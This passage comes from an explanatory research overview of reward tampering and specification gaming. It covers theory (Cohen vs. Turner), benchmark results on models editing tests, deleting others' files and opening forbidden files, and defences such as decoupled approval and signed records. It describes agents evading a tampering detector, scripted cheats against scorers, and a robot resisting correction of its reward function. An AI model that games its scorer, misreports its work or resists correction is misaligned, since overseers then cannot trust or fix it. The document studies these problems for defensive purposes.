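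The fourth assumption depends on how far ahead the agent plans, as some invented numbers show. Suppose honest work earns 0.6 per step and the agent gives the camera hypothesis only a 10 percent chance of being right. It considers holding up a card that reads 1. If the camera hypothesis is right, it will earn 1 instead of 0.6 on this and every later step. If the hypothesis is wrong, the agent wastes at most one step's work. Over $N$ steps, the test is worth running when

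$$0.1 \times 0.4N > 0.9 \times 0.6,$$

which means 14 steps or more. At a 1 percent chance, the agent would need to plan 149 steps ahead. An agent with long-range plans can therefore have a reason to try tampering even when it strongly doubts that tampering will pay, while an agent that cares only about the next few steps does not.

### Whether training with rewards makes an agent want reward

These assumptions describe an agent that already chooses its actions to get as much reward as possible. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that training does not usually produce such an agent. He calls an agent a *reward optimizer* if it reliably prefers getting reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without getting reward.

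Turner imagines a person who trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens whatever in the robot's network led to that action, such as recognising trash and reaching for it. Suppose the robot later works out what the button does and could press it. Nothing in its training has strengthened a tendency to seek button presses, so it has no obvious motive to press the button. A clever robot that cares about clearing trash would also have a reason to avoid the button, because it would foresee that pressing it would teach it to press buttons instead of clearing trash.

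Mathematicians have proved that some reinforcement-learning algorithms eventually find the behavior that earns the most reward, and that behavior might include tampering. Turner answers that these proofs rely on conditions that don't hold in the real world. An AI that tried every possible action at least once would soon destroy itself, so a practical agent won't explore that thoroughly and may never try the button. If the agent might press it by accident early in training, he advises keeping the button out of reach until the agent can foresee what pressing it would do.

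Another objection is that training selects for reward and so must produce agents that pursue it. Turner replies that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training equally favors agents that seek the goal, agents that seek red objects and agents that seek reward. He adds that evolution selected people for passing on their genes without making this their main aim.

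Turner and Cohen both start from the observation that reward and success at the task occur together during training. Cohen concludes that a rational agent will run experiments to separate them, while Turner holds that an agent that has come to care about the task has little interest in the results.

#### What each side denies

Turner rejects a premise behind all six of Cohen's assumptions, that the trained agent picks actions because it predicts they will bring reward. Cohen answers this objection under his first assumption, as if the critics doubted that an agent would form hypotheses about the origin of its reward, but Turner's robot knows where its reward comes from.

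Cohen defends this premise with the example of a system that keeps landing in unfamiliar video games and plays each one 50 times. To do well, it has to find out early what produces reward in the new game and then do that, which amounts to pursuing reward on purpose. A system that performs well across many settings must therefore be able to pursue reward, and Cohen expects it to discover that the same strategy works elsewhere. One critic replied that people approach a new game with ideas about what counts as success and adjust them as they play. Cohen considers this the same strategy, provided that reward measures success.

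He concedes that an agent could become superhuman at chess by trying to win, without caring about reward. The video-game argument is also incomplete, because a system that can pursue a game's score need not pursue its own training signal. The score is part of the task, and it differs from the training signal only when the system has a chance to tamper.

The two also disagree about what human behavior shows. Turner cites the fact that most people don't spend their lives stimulating the reward circuits in their brains as evidence for his view. Cohen replies that people are born with many drives they didn't learn from reward, so human behavior is a poor guide to a system trained by reinforcement alone. A language model is also a poor example of such a system, since it learns from a huge amount of human writing before any reinforcement. Turner wrote that he hadn't yet analysed that case.

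In 2023 Turner added a note limiting his essay to *model-free policy-gradient* methods, which adjust an agent directly based on the rewards for actions it has tried. Other methods predict the rewards for actions the agent hasn't tried and choose the action with the highest prediction, which is much closer to what Cohen describes. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, an online question about the dispute, reports that the writer Gwern considers reward the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms.

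Turner also allowed for an exception to his argument. If an agent trains on many tasks, each task strengthens its own skills only occasionally, but any tendency to seek reward could be useful in all of them. The o3 checkpoints became more responsive to their grader's supposed preferences during training, which is consistent with this exception. This doesn't settle the dispute, because a model could respond to those preferences while also having other goals.

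### Judging the future by the present reward function

Even an agent that does plan for reward need not gain by rewriting its reward function. Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, describe a design called *current-reward-function optimization*. (Hutter is also one of Cohen's co-authors.) In the notation used earlier, an ordinary reward maximizer at time $k$ tries to maximize

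$$\sum_{t=k}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_t),$$

where $m$ is the last step and $\Theta_t$ describes whatever reward function is in place at time $t$. The alternative agent maximizes

$$\sum_{t=k}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_k).$$

An agent can score every imagined future with its current reward function. Such an agent gains nothing by flipping the rock tile in the rocks-and-diamonds gridworld, because it still counts each rock as $-1$ when it considers a future in which the tile reads $+1$.

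The design works only for an agent that plans by predicting future states and can apply its current reward function to those predictions. Most language models don't choose actions this way. The reward function runs in the training software, and the model usually can't access it while working.

The design also doesn't prevent input tampering. An agent whose reward function scores camera images could still hang a photograph in front of the lens, because its current function would score the photograph highly. Everitt and colleagues therefore combine the design with a second principle, that the reward should depend on the agent's estimate of the actual state of the world. In his essay, Cohen objects that this requires designers to supply an accurate model of the world, which they can't do outside simple settings. He also regards rewriting the function as a "phantom" problem for planning agents,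 because an agent that already knows its reward function doesn't need to model it as something its actions can change, and so won't plan to change it.

#### Protecting the wrong function

An agent of this kind may also resist correction. Suppose a delivery robot's reward function gives it 1 point per parcel and ignores damage. The robot delivers ten parcels a day and breaks several. Tonight its owner will install a corrected function that would make it deliver five parcels a day with care. The current function scores tomorrow at 10 points without the update and 5 with it. If the robot accounts for how the new function will change its behavior, it should give up as many as four deliveries to avoid the update.

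This is tampering in the sense defined earlier, because the owner was relying on the correction. The robot does it to keep its reward function the same.

Everitt and colleagues also consider an agent that ignores how its future behavior will change. It plans as if it would always follow its present function, so it expects 10 points from tomorrow whether or not the owner installs the update, and it has no reason to give anything up to avoid the update. The drawback is that it may start plans it will later abandon. For example, a robot may load ten parcels tonight but deliver only five tomorrow.

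Turner's trash-collecting robot reasons much like the robot that avoids the update. It leaves the button alone because pressing it would change what the robot cares about. But it might also stop people from pressing the button if their presses would change what it cares about. In a note to Turner's essay, Quintin Pope says that an AI would probably want control of the button for this reason. Even if Turner is right that trained agents rarely value reward, they may have a motive to tamper with the process that trains them.

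### A training process that knows nothing and a model that knows a lot

Part of the dispute comes from using "the agent" for both the process that does the training and the model that comes out of it. The process can be very simple. In REINFORCE, one of the methods Turner's note covers, the basic adjustment to a model's weights $\theta$ after it takes action $a$ in situation $s$ is

$$\Delta\theta = \eta\, R\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s).$$

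Here $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability the model gives to the action, $R$ is the recorded reward, and $\eta$ is a small number that sets the size of the adjustment. The gradient $\nabla_\theta$ gives the direction of the weight change that makes the action more likely. A larger reward produces a larger change in that direction.

The update rule contains no description of the scorer. It reinforces whatever the model did to earn a 1 in the same way, whether the model finished its work or overwrote the test file. The rule can't target the test file because it can't represent one, but a language model can. Knowledge of the scorer enters through the model's proposals, and the update rule reinforces those that score well. This is why reinforcement learning on a language model counts as informed search, even though its update rule contains no more information about the scorer than random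 mutation does.

Training can quickly make tampering common, even if a model rarely tries it at first. Suppose a model tampers in 1 of 10,000 attempts and always earns a reward of 1 when it does, while its honest attempts earn 0.2 on average. As a simplification, suppose each round of training makes a behavior more common in proportion to its reward. The ratio of tampering to honest attempts then grows fivefold every round, and after six rounds most attempts are tampering. If honest attempts earn 0.9 on average, this takes 88 rounds. Tampering therefore spreads fastest on tasks where honest attempts rarely succeed.

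This growth needs at least one proposal to start from, which supports Turner's point that reward acts through what the agent has tried. But the same weights affect many behaviors, so reinforcing one can make others more likely, as when Anthropic's model went from flattery and altering checklists to rewriting its reward function. Keeping a model away from the reward button during training, as Turner suggests, doesn't guarantee that it will leave the button alone later.

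After training, a model that tampers only out of habit would probably do so mainly in situations like those it trained in, whereas a model with the goal of getting a high score could look for new ways to do so.

### How often capable models cheat

EleutherAI measured ability and inclination separately by testing models with and without a request to look for exploits. It trained two models, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B, on examples of exploits, then gave them problems containing 13 new kinds of exploit. Each model found about 35 percent of the exploits when asked to look. Without that request, GPT-OSS still used an exploit in about 25 percent of cases, and Qwen in fewer than 5 percent. Assuming the models could also have found on request any exploit they used unprompted, GPT-OSS used about 70 percent of the exploits it could find, and Qwen less than 15 percent.

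Studies that cover more models usually record only how often the models cheat. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (May 2026) tested models, mostly from 2025, in eight settings and counted any unintended action that scored well. In one setting, the model had to summarise several articles, but one of the files was empty. A program checked only the format of the answers, so the model could pass by inventing a summary. In another, the model had to write code that passed a set of tests, one of which expected a wrong answer.

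None of the eight settings requires a model to change its scorer, so the study mainly measures gaming. Two settings come close to input tampering, because the scorer works as intended but receives misleading information. A customer-service model can keep its average rating high by offering the rating link to friendly customers more often than to angry ones. A sales model can reach its quota by recording sales that don't count.

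Every leading model cheated in most of the settings. Grok 4 had the highest average rate, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 had the lowest. The researchers also compared four openly available models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. The cheating rate rose in all four, by 32 to 170 percent. On average, it rose by 301 percent in the coding settings and 43 percent in the others.

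Some of this increase reflects ability, because some earlier models couldn't get far enough in the harder settings to cheat. More time to reason had a weaker effect. All six models in that comparison cheated more at high reasoning effort than at low, but for three of them the difference was within the margin of error. The two Claude models cheated at least as much with no explicit reasoning, so they didn't need to write out a plan first.

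The newest figures come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026), a security company's public record of its own safety tests. It gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Some figures in the table come directly from the tracker, and others are tracker figures reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

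| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

These rates don't isolate tampering either. According to Faisal, they combine tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using. The deletion was destructive but didn't affect the scorer. A model with a rate of 4 percent might tamper in all of those cases or in none. Small differences between models also mean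 little, since the rate for Claude Opus 5.5 could fall anywhere from 1.2 to 7.8 percent within the margin of error.

The large differences are still hard to explain by capability. GPT-6.2 Astra is one of the strongest models in the table and cheated least, while Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated about 80 times as often. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than its predecessor, Opus 5. The seven lowest rates all belong to OpenAI and Anthropic models, which suggests that how a developer trains its models strongly affects how often they cheat. The spread is evidence against any forecast that a model will tamper more often simply because it is more capable. It doesn't contradict the asymmetry claim, which concerns what an informed search can aim at.

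A low rate may also mean that the tests missed some cheating. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) treats the figures in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* as lower bounds because the language model that checks for cheating can overlook cases. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, Rogero (2026) argues that more capable models cheat in more sophisticated ways, which could make their cheating harder to detect.

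The same model can also cheat far more often in some settings than in others. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents, counting any cheat meant to pass an automatic check. When agents worked in teams and knew that passing the visible tests was enough, 33 percent cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated. After an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 percent still cheated. On a new problem with no earlier submissions to copy, 70 percent of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat again, compared with 32 percent of those that had seen an empty record.

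## Which defences work against each

A more accurate scorer defends against gaming, but preventing tampering requires keeping the scorer, its data and its execution out of the candidate's reach. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) gives an example that shows why neither defence can replace the other. An AI manages a country's economy and earns reward from figures such as unemployment, inflation and GDP. If the figures leave out something people care about, the AI can sacrifice it and still score well. Adding the missing item fixes this. But the AI might also influence the surveys so that reported unemployment falls while real unemployment stays the same. Adding more figures wouldn't prevent that. The government would have to keep the AI away from the people and methods that produce the figures, but doing so wouldn't fix the problem of missing items.

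### Locking one part at a time

Atinafu and Cohen tested two protections separately and together. Their agents trained small prediction models and reported a test score. An agent could raise the score by tampering with the evaluation script or by reading the test answers during training. Scripted attackers tried both methods under four arrangements of these protections.

| Protection | Editing the evaluation script | Reading the test answers |
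|---|---|---|
| None | Succeeded | Succeeded |
| A trusted copy of the script computes the score | Blocked | Succeeded |
| No access to test data during training | Succeeded | Blocked |
| Both protections | Blocked | Blocked |

The outcome was the same in all 120 runs of each arrangement with each of two language models. Neither protection addresses gaming, because a trusted script with secret answers can still apply a bad rule. Scoring with a trusted copy also made the median run about 25 to 31 percent longer when real agents did the work.

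The real agents, which were not told to cheat, tried to edit only the script. They never read the test answers under any arrangement, so locking the script did not push them towards copying. This is weak evidence about current agents, because both language models were small and old. The rate of attempted edits was exactly half for both models, but it combines two kinds of agent, so one kind may have tried every time and the other never.

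### Tests that agents can edit, read or not see

Zhong and colleagues compared similar protections in *ImpossibleBench*, which adapted its impossible tasks from two existing benchmarks, one of programming puzzles and one of bug fixes in large software projects. Some tasks had a wrong expected answer in one test, and others had an extra test that required a different answer to the same question. The prompt told agents to stop and explain if they found a faulty test. GPT-5 cheated on 76 percent of the bug fixes with a wrong expected answer and 54 percent of those with contradictory tests, but on only 2.9 percent of the puzzles with a wrong expected answer.

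How well write protection worked depended on how each model cheated. On the contradictory bug fixes, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79 percent of their cheats. Read-only tests were therefore especially effective against Claude Opus 4.1, which suggests that it mostly didn't switch to another method. GPT-5 and o3 cheated in more varied ways. They edited tests, recognised test inputs, counted calls and redefined equality, and each method made up more than 14 percent of their cheats. Write protection stops only the edits, while the other three methods require better tests or stricter rules about outputs. Zhong and colleagues recommend hiding tests or making them read-only where possible, though hiding them also hurt performance on honest work.

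Allowing agents up to ten submissions, with feedback on failed tests, raised the average pass rate on the original bug fixes from 80 to 83 percent, but it also raised cheating on the contradictory ones from 33 to 38 percent. Letting agents report a faulty task to a person and stop reduced GPT-5's cheating from 54 to 9 percent and o3's from 49 to 12 percent, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. Without this option, there was no way to record that a task was impossible, so an honest agent could only fail.

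### A read-only scorer with shortcuts in the data

*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave seven agents a read-only evaluator and left shortcuts in the data. The agents had to predict a value or a label from tables with 50 numeric columns. They tried to maximise their score on a public test set, and the researchers then rescored their solutions on data the agents had never seen.

In one task, several rows came from the same source, such as a user or a device. The target for a row from source $e$ was

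$$y = \beta^\top x + b_e + \text{noise}.$$

The 50 columns, $x$, predict the first term. The offset $b_e$ is the same for every row from one source, but the columns contain no information about it. About 40 percent of the variation in the target comes from the columns, 40 percent from the offset and 20 percent from noise. A model that uses only the columns, as intended, therefore leaves about 60 percent of the variation unexplained. If an agent instead looks up the four training rows from the same source and averages their targets, about 25 percent is left unexplained, with 20 percent coming from noise in the test row and 5 percent from noise in the average. The hidden data contained only new sources, which had no training rows to look up.

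In another task, each public test row had near-copies in the training data with exactly the same target. In a third, the labels were coin flips, so an agent could score consistently above 50 percent only by fitting the public labels.

Two language-model judges classified 57.1 percent of runs as reward hacking. The rate was 82.5 percent for the shared sources, 72.5 percent for the near-copies and 16.3 percent for the coin flips. Among the agents, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate, at 76.1 percent, and Kimi K2.5 had the lowest, at 20.8 percent. Kimi's rate is low partly because more than half of its runs recorded no experiments.

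Adding a warning against duplicates, overlapping sources and other shortcuts lowered the average rate only from 60.2 to 54.0 percent. Instructions worked better on *ImpossibleBench*'s puzzles, where the strictest prompt cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92 percent to 1 percent but still left o3's at 33 percent.

Some of this behavior may not be cheating. Looking up a user's past values is ordinary practice if the finished model will serve the same users, and the basic instructions didn't say it would face new ones. But if the score is supposed to measure performance on new users, the public test set is a poor test, and the fix is to test on new users. Locking the evaluator wouldn't help, because the shortcut works without tampering with it.

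The experiment can't show whether the read-only evaluator led agents to these shortcuts, because no agent had a writable one for comparison. There is little sign elsewhere that blocking one route moves cheating to another. Atinafu and Cohen's agents didn't start copying, Claude Opus 4.1 mostly didn't replace its test edits with other cheats, and GenProg, the random program-repair system, found no new exploits after researchers closed its old ones. But none of these systems had a long training run in which to look for another route.

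### Feedback that nobody can lock away

Designers can isolate a file more easily than a person. A user who supervises an assistant has to talk to it, which gives it a chance to influence her ratings. For such cases, *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proposes a training method under which the agent can still corrupt its feedback but gains nothing by doing so.

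The method uses *approval*, a supervisor's rating of how good an action would be, including its long-term consequences. The agent therefore only has to choose the action with the highest approval at each step and never plans for later ratings. In ordinary training on approval, the supervisor rates the action the agent has just taken. If that action corrupts the feedback, it inflates its own rating, and training makes it more common. *Decoupled approval* changes each training step as follows:

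1. The agent picks an action $a$ from its policy and carries it out.
2. It independently picks another action $k$, the *query*, from the same policy.
3. The supervisor rates $k$, which the agent may never carry out.
4. If $a$ corrupts the feedback, it changes the rating of $k$.
5. Training makes $k$ more or less likely according to that rating.

Suppose the agent can either work or press a button that adds 10 to whatever rating arrives. The supervisor's true ratings are 1 for working and 0 for pressing the button, and the agent currently does each half the time.

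| | Work | Press the button |
|---|---|---|
| True approval | 1 | 0 |
| Average rating if the supervisor rates the action taken | 1 | 10 |
| Average rating if the supervisor rates an independent query | 6 | 5 |

With an independent query, the button adds an average of 5 points to both ratings. Working stays one point ahead, as it should.

The general proof is short. Let $\delta(s,k)$ be the true approval of query $k$ in state $s$, and let $c_{s'}$ be the amount that corruption adds in the next state, $s'$. The average update to the policy is then proportional to

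$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k)+c_{s'})\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)\big] + \mathbb{E}[c_{s'}]\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)\big].$$

The corruption separates into its own term because it depends on the action taken, and the query is independent of that action. The last factor is zero because the probabilities of all actions must add up to 1, so they can't all rise together. Corruption therefore doesn't change the average update, although it may make individual updates noisier.

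The proof assumes that corruption adds the same amount to every rating, so it fails for what Uesato and colleagues call "self-aggrandizing actions", which raise only their own ratings. Suppose the button adds 10 only when the supervisor is rating the act of pressing it. An agent that presses it half the time gets an average rating of 5 for pressing and 1 for working, so it learns to press. If it presses only 5 percent of the time, the average rating for pressing is 0.5, and working is still rated higher. Uesato and colleagues suspect that the method may also work against many real forms of corruption as long as the agent rarely tries them.

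Decoupling also does nothing about gaming. If the supervisor mistakenly rates a bad action above a good one, the agent learns the mistake.

#### A test with movable blocks

Kumar and colleagues built REALab, a simulated three-dimensional world, to test methods like this one. It stores feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push or carry. They measured tampering by comparing the number written to the blocks with the number the agent read from them. They assumed the written number was accurate, which kept gaming out of the experiment.

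In Uesato and colleagues' main task, an agent had to collect small apples worth 1 point each, then open a door to a large apple worth 10, which ended the episode. They tried decoupling with *Q-learning*, which estimates the value of each action, and with a *policy gradient*, which adjusts the probabilities of actions directly.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
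| Ordinary reward, Q-learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary reward with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Reward the agent can't corrupt | 6% | 14.8 |

The 6 percent in the last row is the baseline rate of disturbing the blocks when doing so earns no reward. Decoupled approval with a policy gradient matched this rate. Much of the improvement over ordinary reward came from approval alone, because agents trained on approval alone didn't plan ahead to tamper. They collected apples until their route took them past a block, then picked it up. Decoupling removed most of the remaining tampering.

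The tampering detector caught every case in a separate agent, but an agent trained against it learned to game it by moving the two blocks alternately, a little at a time. That agent tampered without setting off the detector in 46 percent of episodes.

The results show what the agents had an incentive to learn, but not whether people could train them this way. The supervisor was a network that had already learned from the true reward, and training took roughly 100 million steps. A human supervisor would have to judge many actions without seeing their outcomes. The agents also had no language or coding ability, so the experiment can't show how well the method would work against a language model that can persuade its supervisor.

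### Signed records and scripted cheats

A scorer that checks only the final result can miss how the agent reached it, and an agent's own report may be false. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) argues that existing defences rely largely on fixes for particular tasks, instructions in the prompt and detectors that run afterwards. None of these provides reusable evidence that a run stayed within its intended limits.

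*Signed RL Environments* (Ghosh, 2026) describes a way to collect such evidence. The agent works in an isolated container and can act only through recorded routes. A program outside the agent's reach signs a record of every command and attempted network request before it takes effect. It also signs a record each time the operating system reports that the agent has opened a forbidden file. The signatures would reveal any later change to the record. When the agent has finished, a separate checker with no network connection computes the reward from this record and the final state of the task. The checker ignores the agent's account of its work and the wording of its commands, and gives a reward of 1 only if the agent met every requirement.

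This protects the evidence from tampering and gives the scorer more to judge. But a signature doesn't guarantee that the scorer judges the record correctly, so every task must pass a *release gate* before use, in which honest solutions must score 1 and scripted cheats must score 0. The three public tasks come with 4 honest solutions and 40 cheats. Some cheats target the scorer's rule, for example by reporting that tests passed when nobody ran them. Others attack the machinery, such as by trying to kill the program that watches the forbidden files. Most do the whole job honestly except for a single added cheat, so a score of 0 must be due to the cheat. The honest solutions to each task use different methods, which guards against a scorer that accepts only one approach.

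The gate covers only cheats that somebody has thought of. In one task, the agent had to replace a leaked key without exposing the new one. A script that wrote the new key backwards into a file originally scored 1, so Ghosh corrected the scorer and kept the script as a test. The scorer also sometimes gave honest work a 0, which led to further corrections.

The same task forbade agents to open a file containing other services' secrets. Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus 5.5 opened it in 11 of 24 runs, usually while searching the whole project for leftover copies of the old key. A scorer that checked only the final state would have missed this. Ghosh then added a paragraph that named the files to search and said that filtering the search results didn't make opening the others acceptable. The agents didn't open the forbidden file in any of the next 24 runs. Some may therefore have taken "don't open"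 to mean "don't display".

In 127 runs on eight tasks, Opus 5.5 never took a shortcut that the scorer rewarded. The true rate could still be as high as about 2 percent, and only one of the eight tasks is public. Ghosh lists a cheat that still passes that task, which is to write a program that gives a special answer for one pair of version numbers. Above all, nobody has yet trained a model against these scorers, and training would give a model far more than 127 runs to find their weaknesses.

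### Whether to hide the scoring code

Hiding the scoring code gives an optimizer less information to exploit, and two results suggest that this reduces cheating. METR found that o3 cheated far more where it could see the scoring function, and cheating nearly disappeared when Zhong and colleagues hid their tests. But hiding the code also hides mistakes from people who could report them. Outsiders found the faulty test scripts behind GenProg's repairs and the exploit in Sakana's kernels by examining and rerunning the programs.

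A model that can't see the scorer may also guess wrongly, as agents did in OpenAI's July 2026 cybersecurity test. Guessing can also turn into searching for what is hidden. One of Ghosh's scripted cheats submits a program that searches the disk for the hidden test cases while the checker runs it. Hiding the cases from the agent wasn't enough in an earlier version of the checker, because the submitted program could still read them.

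Designers can hide some parts of a scorer and publish others. If the agent can't write to the scorer or run its own code inside it, publishing the scorer's code adds little risk of tampering. It still adds a risk of gaming, because an agent can read the rule and look for gaps, as DeepSeek-R1-Zero did with the script that checked its submissions. But outside reviewers can find the same gaps, and the designer can close them.

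Hiding test data helps even when the scoring rule is public, because an agent that knows the exact inputs can memorise the answers however good the rule is. Ghosh therefore publishes the scoring code and the scripted cheats, but keeps 18 of 21 tasks private and hides some test cases in the public ones. Prasad and colleagues told agents how they would measure errors but withheld a second set of data. On the two tasks with numerical targets, the median error was 1.005 higher on the hidden data than on the public data for runs judged to be reward hacking, compared with 0.012 for the other runs. A hidden set loses its value if developers keep choosing or training agents by their scores on it, since the agents can then fit its quirks without seeing it.
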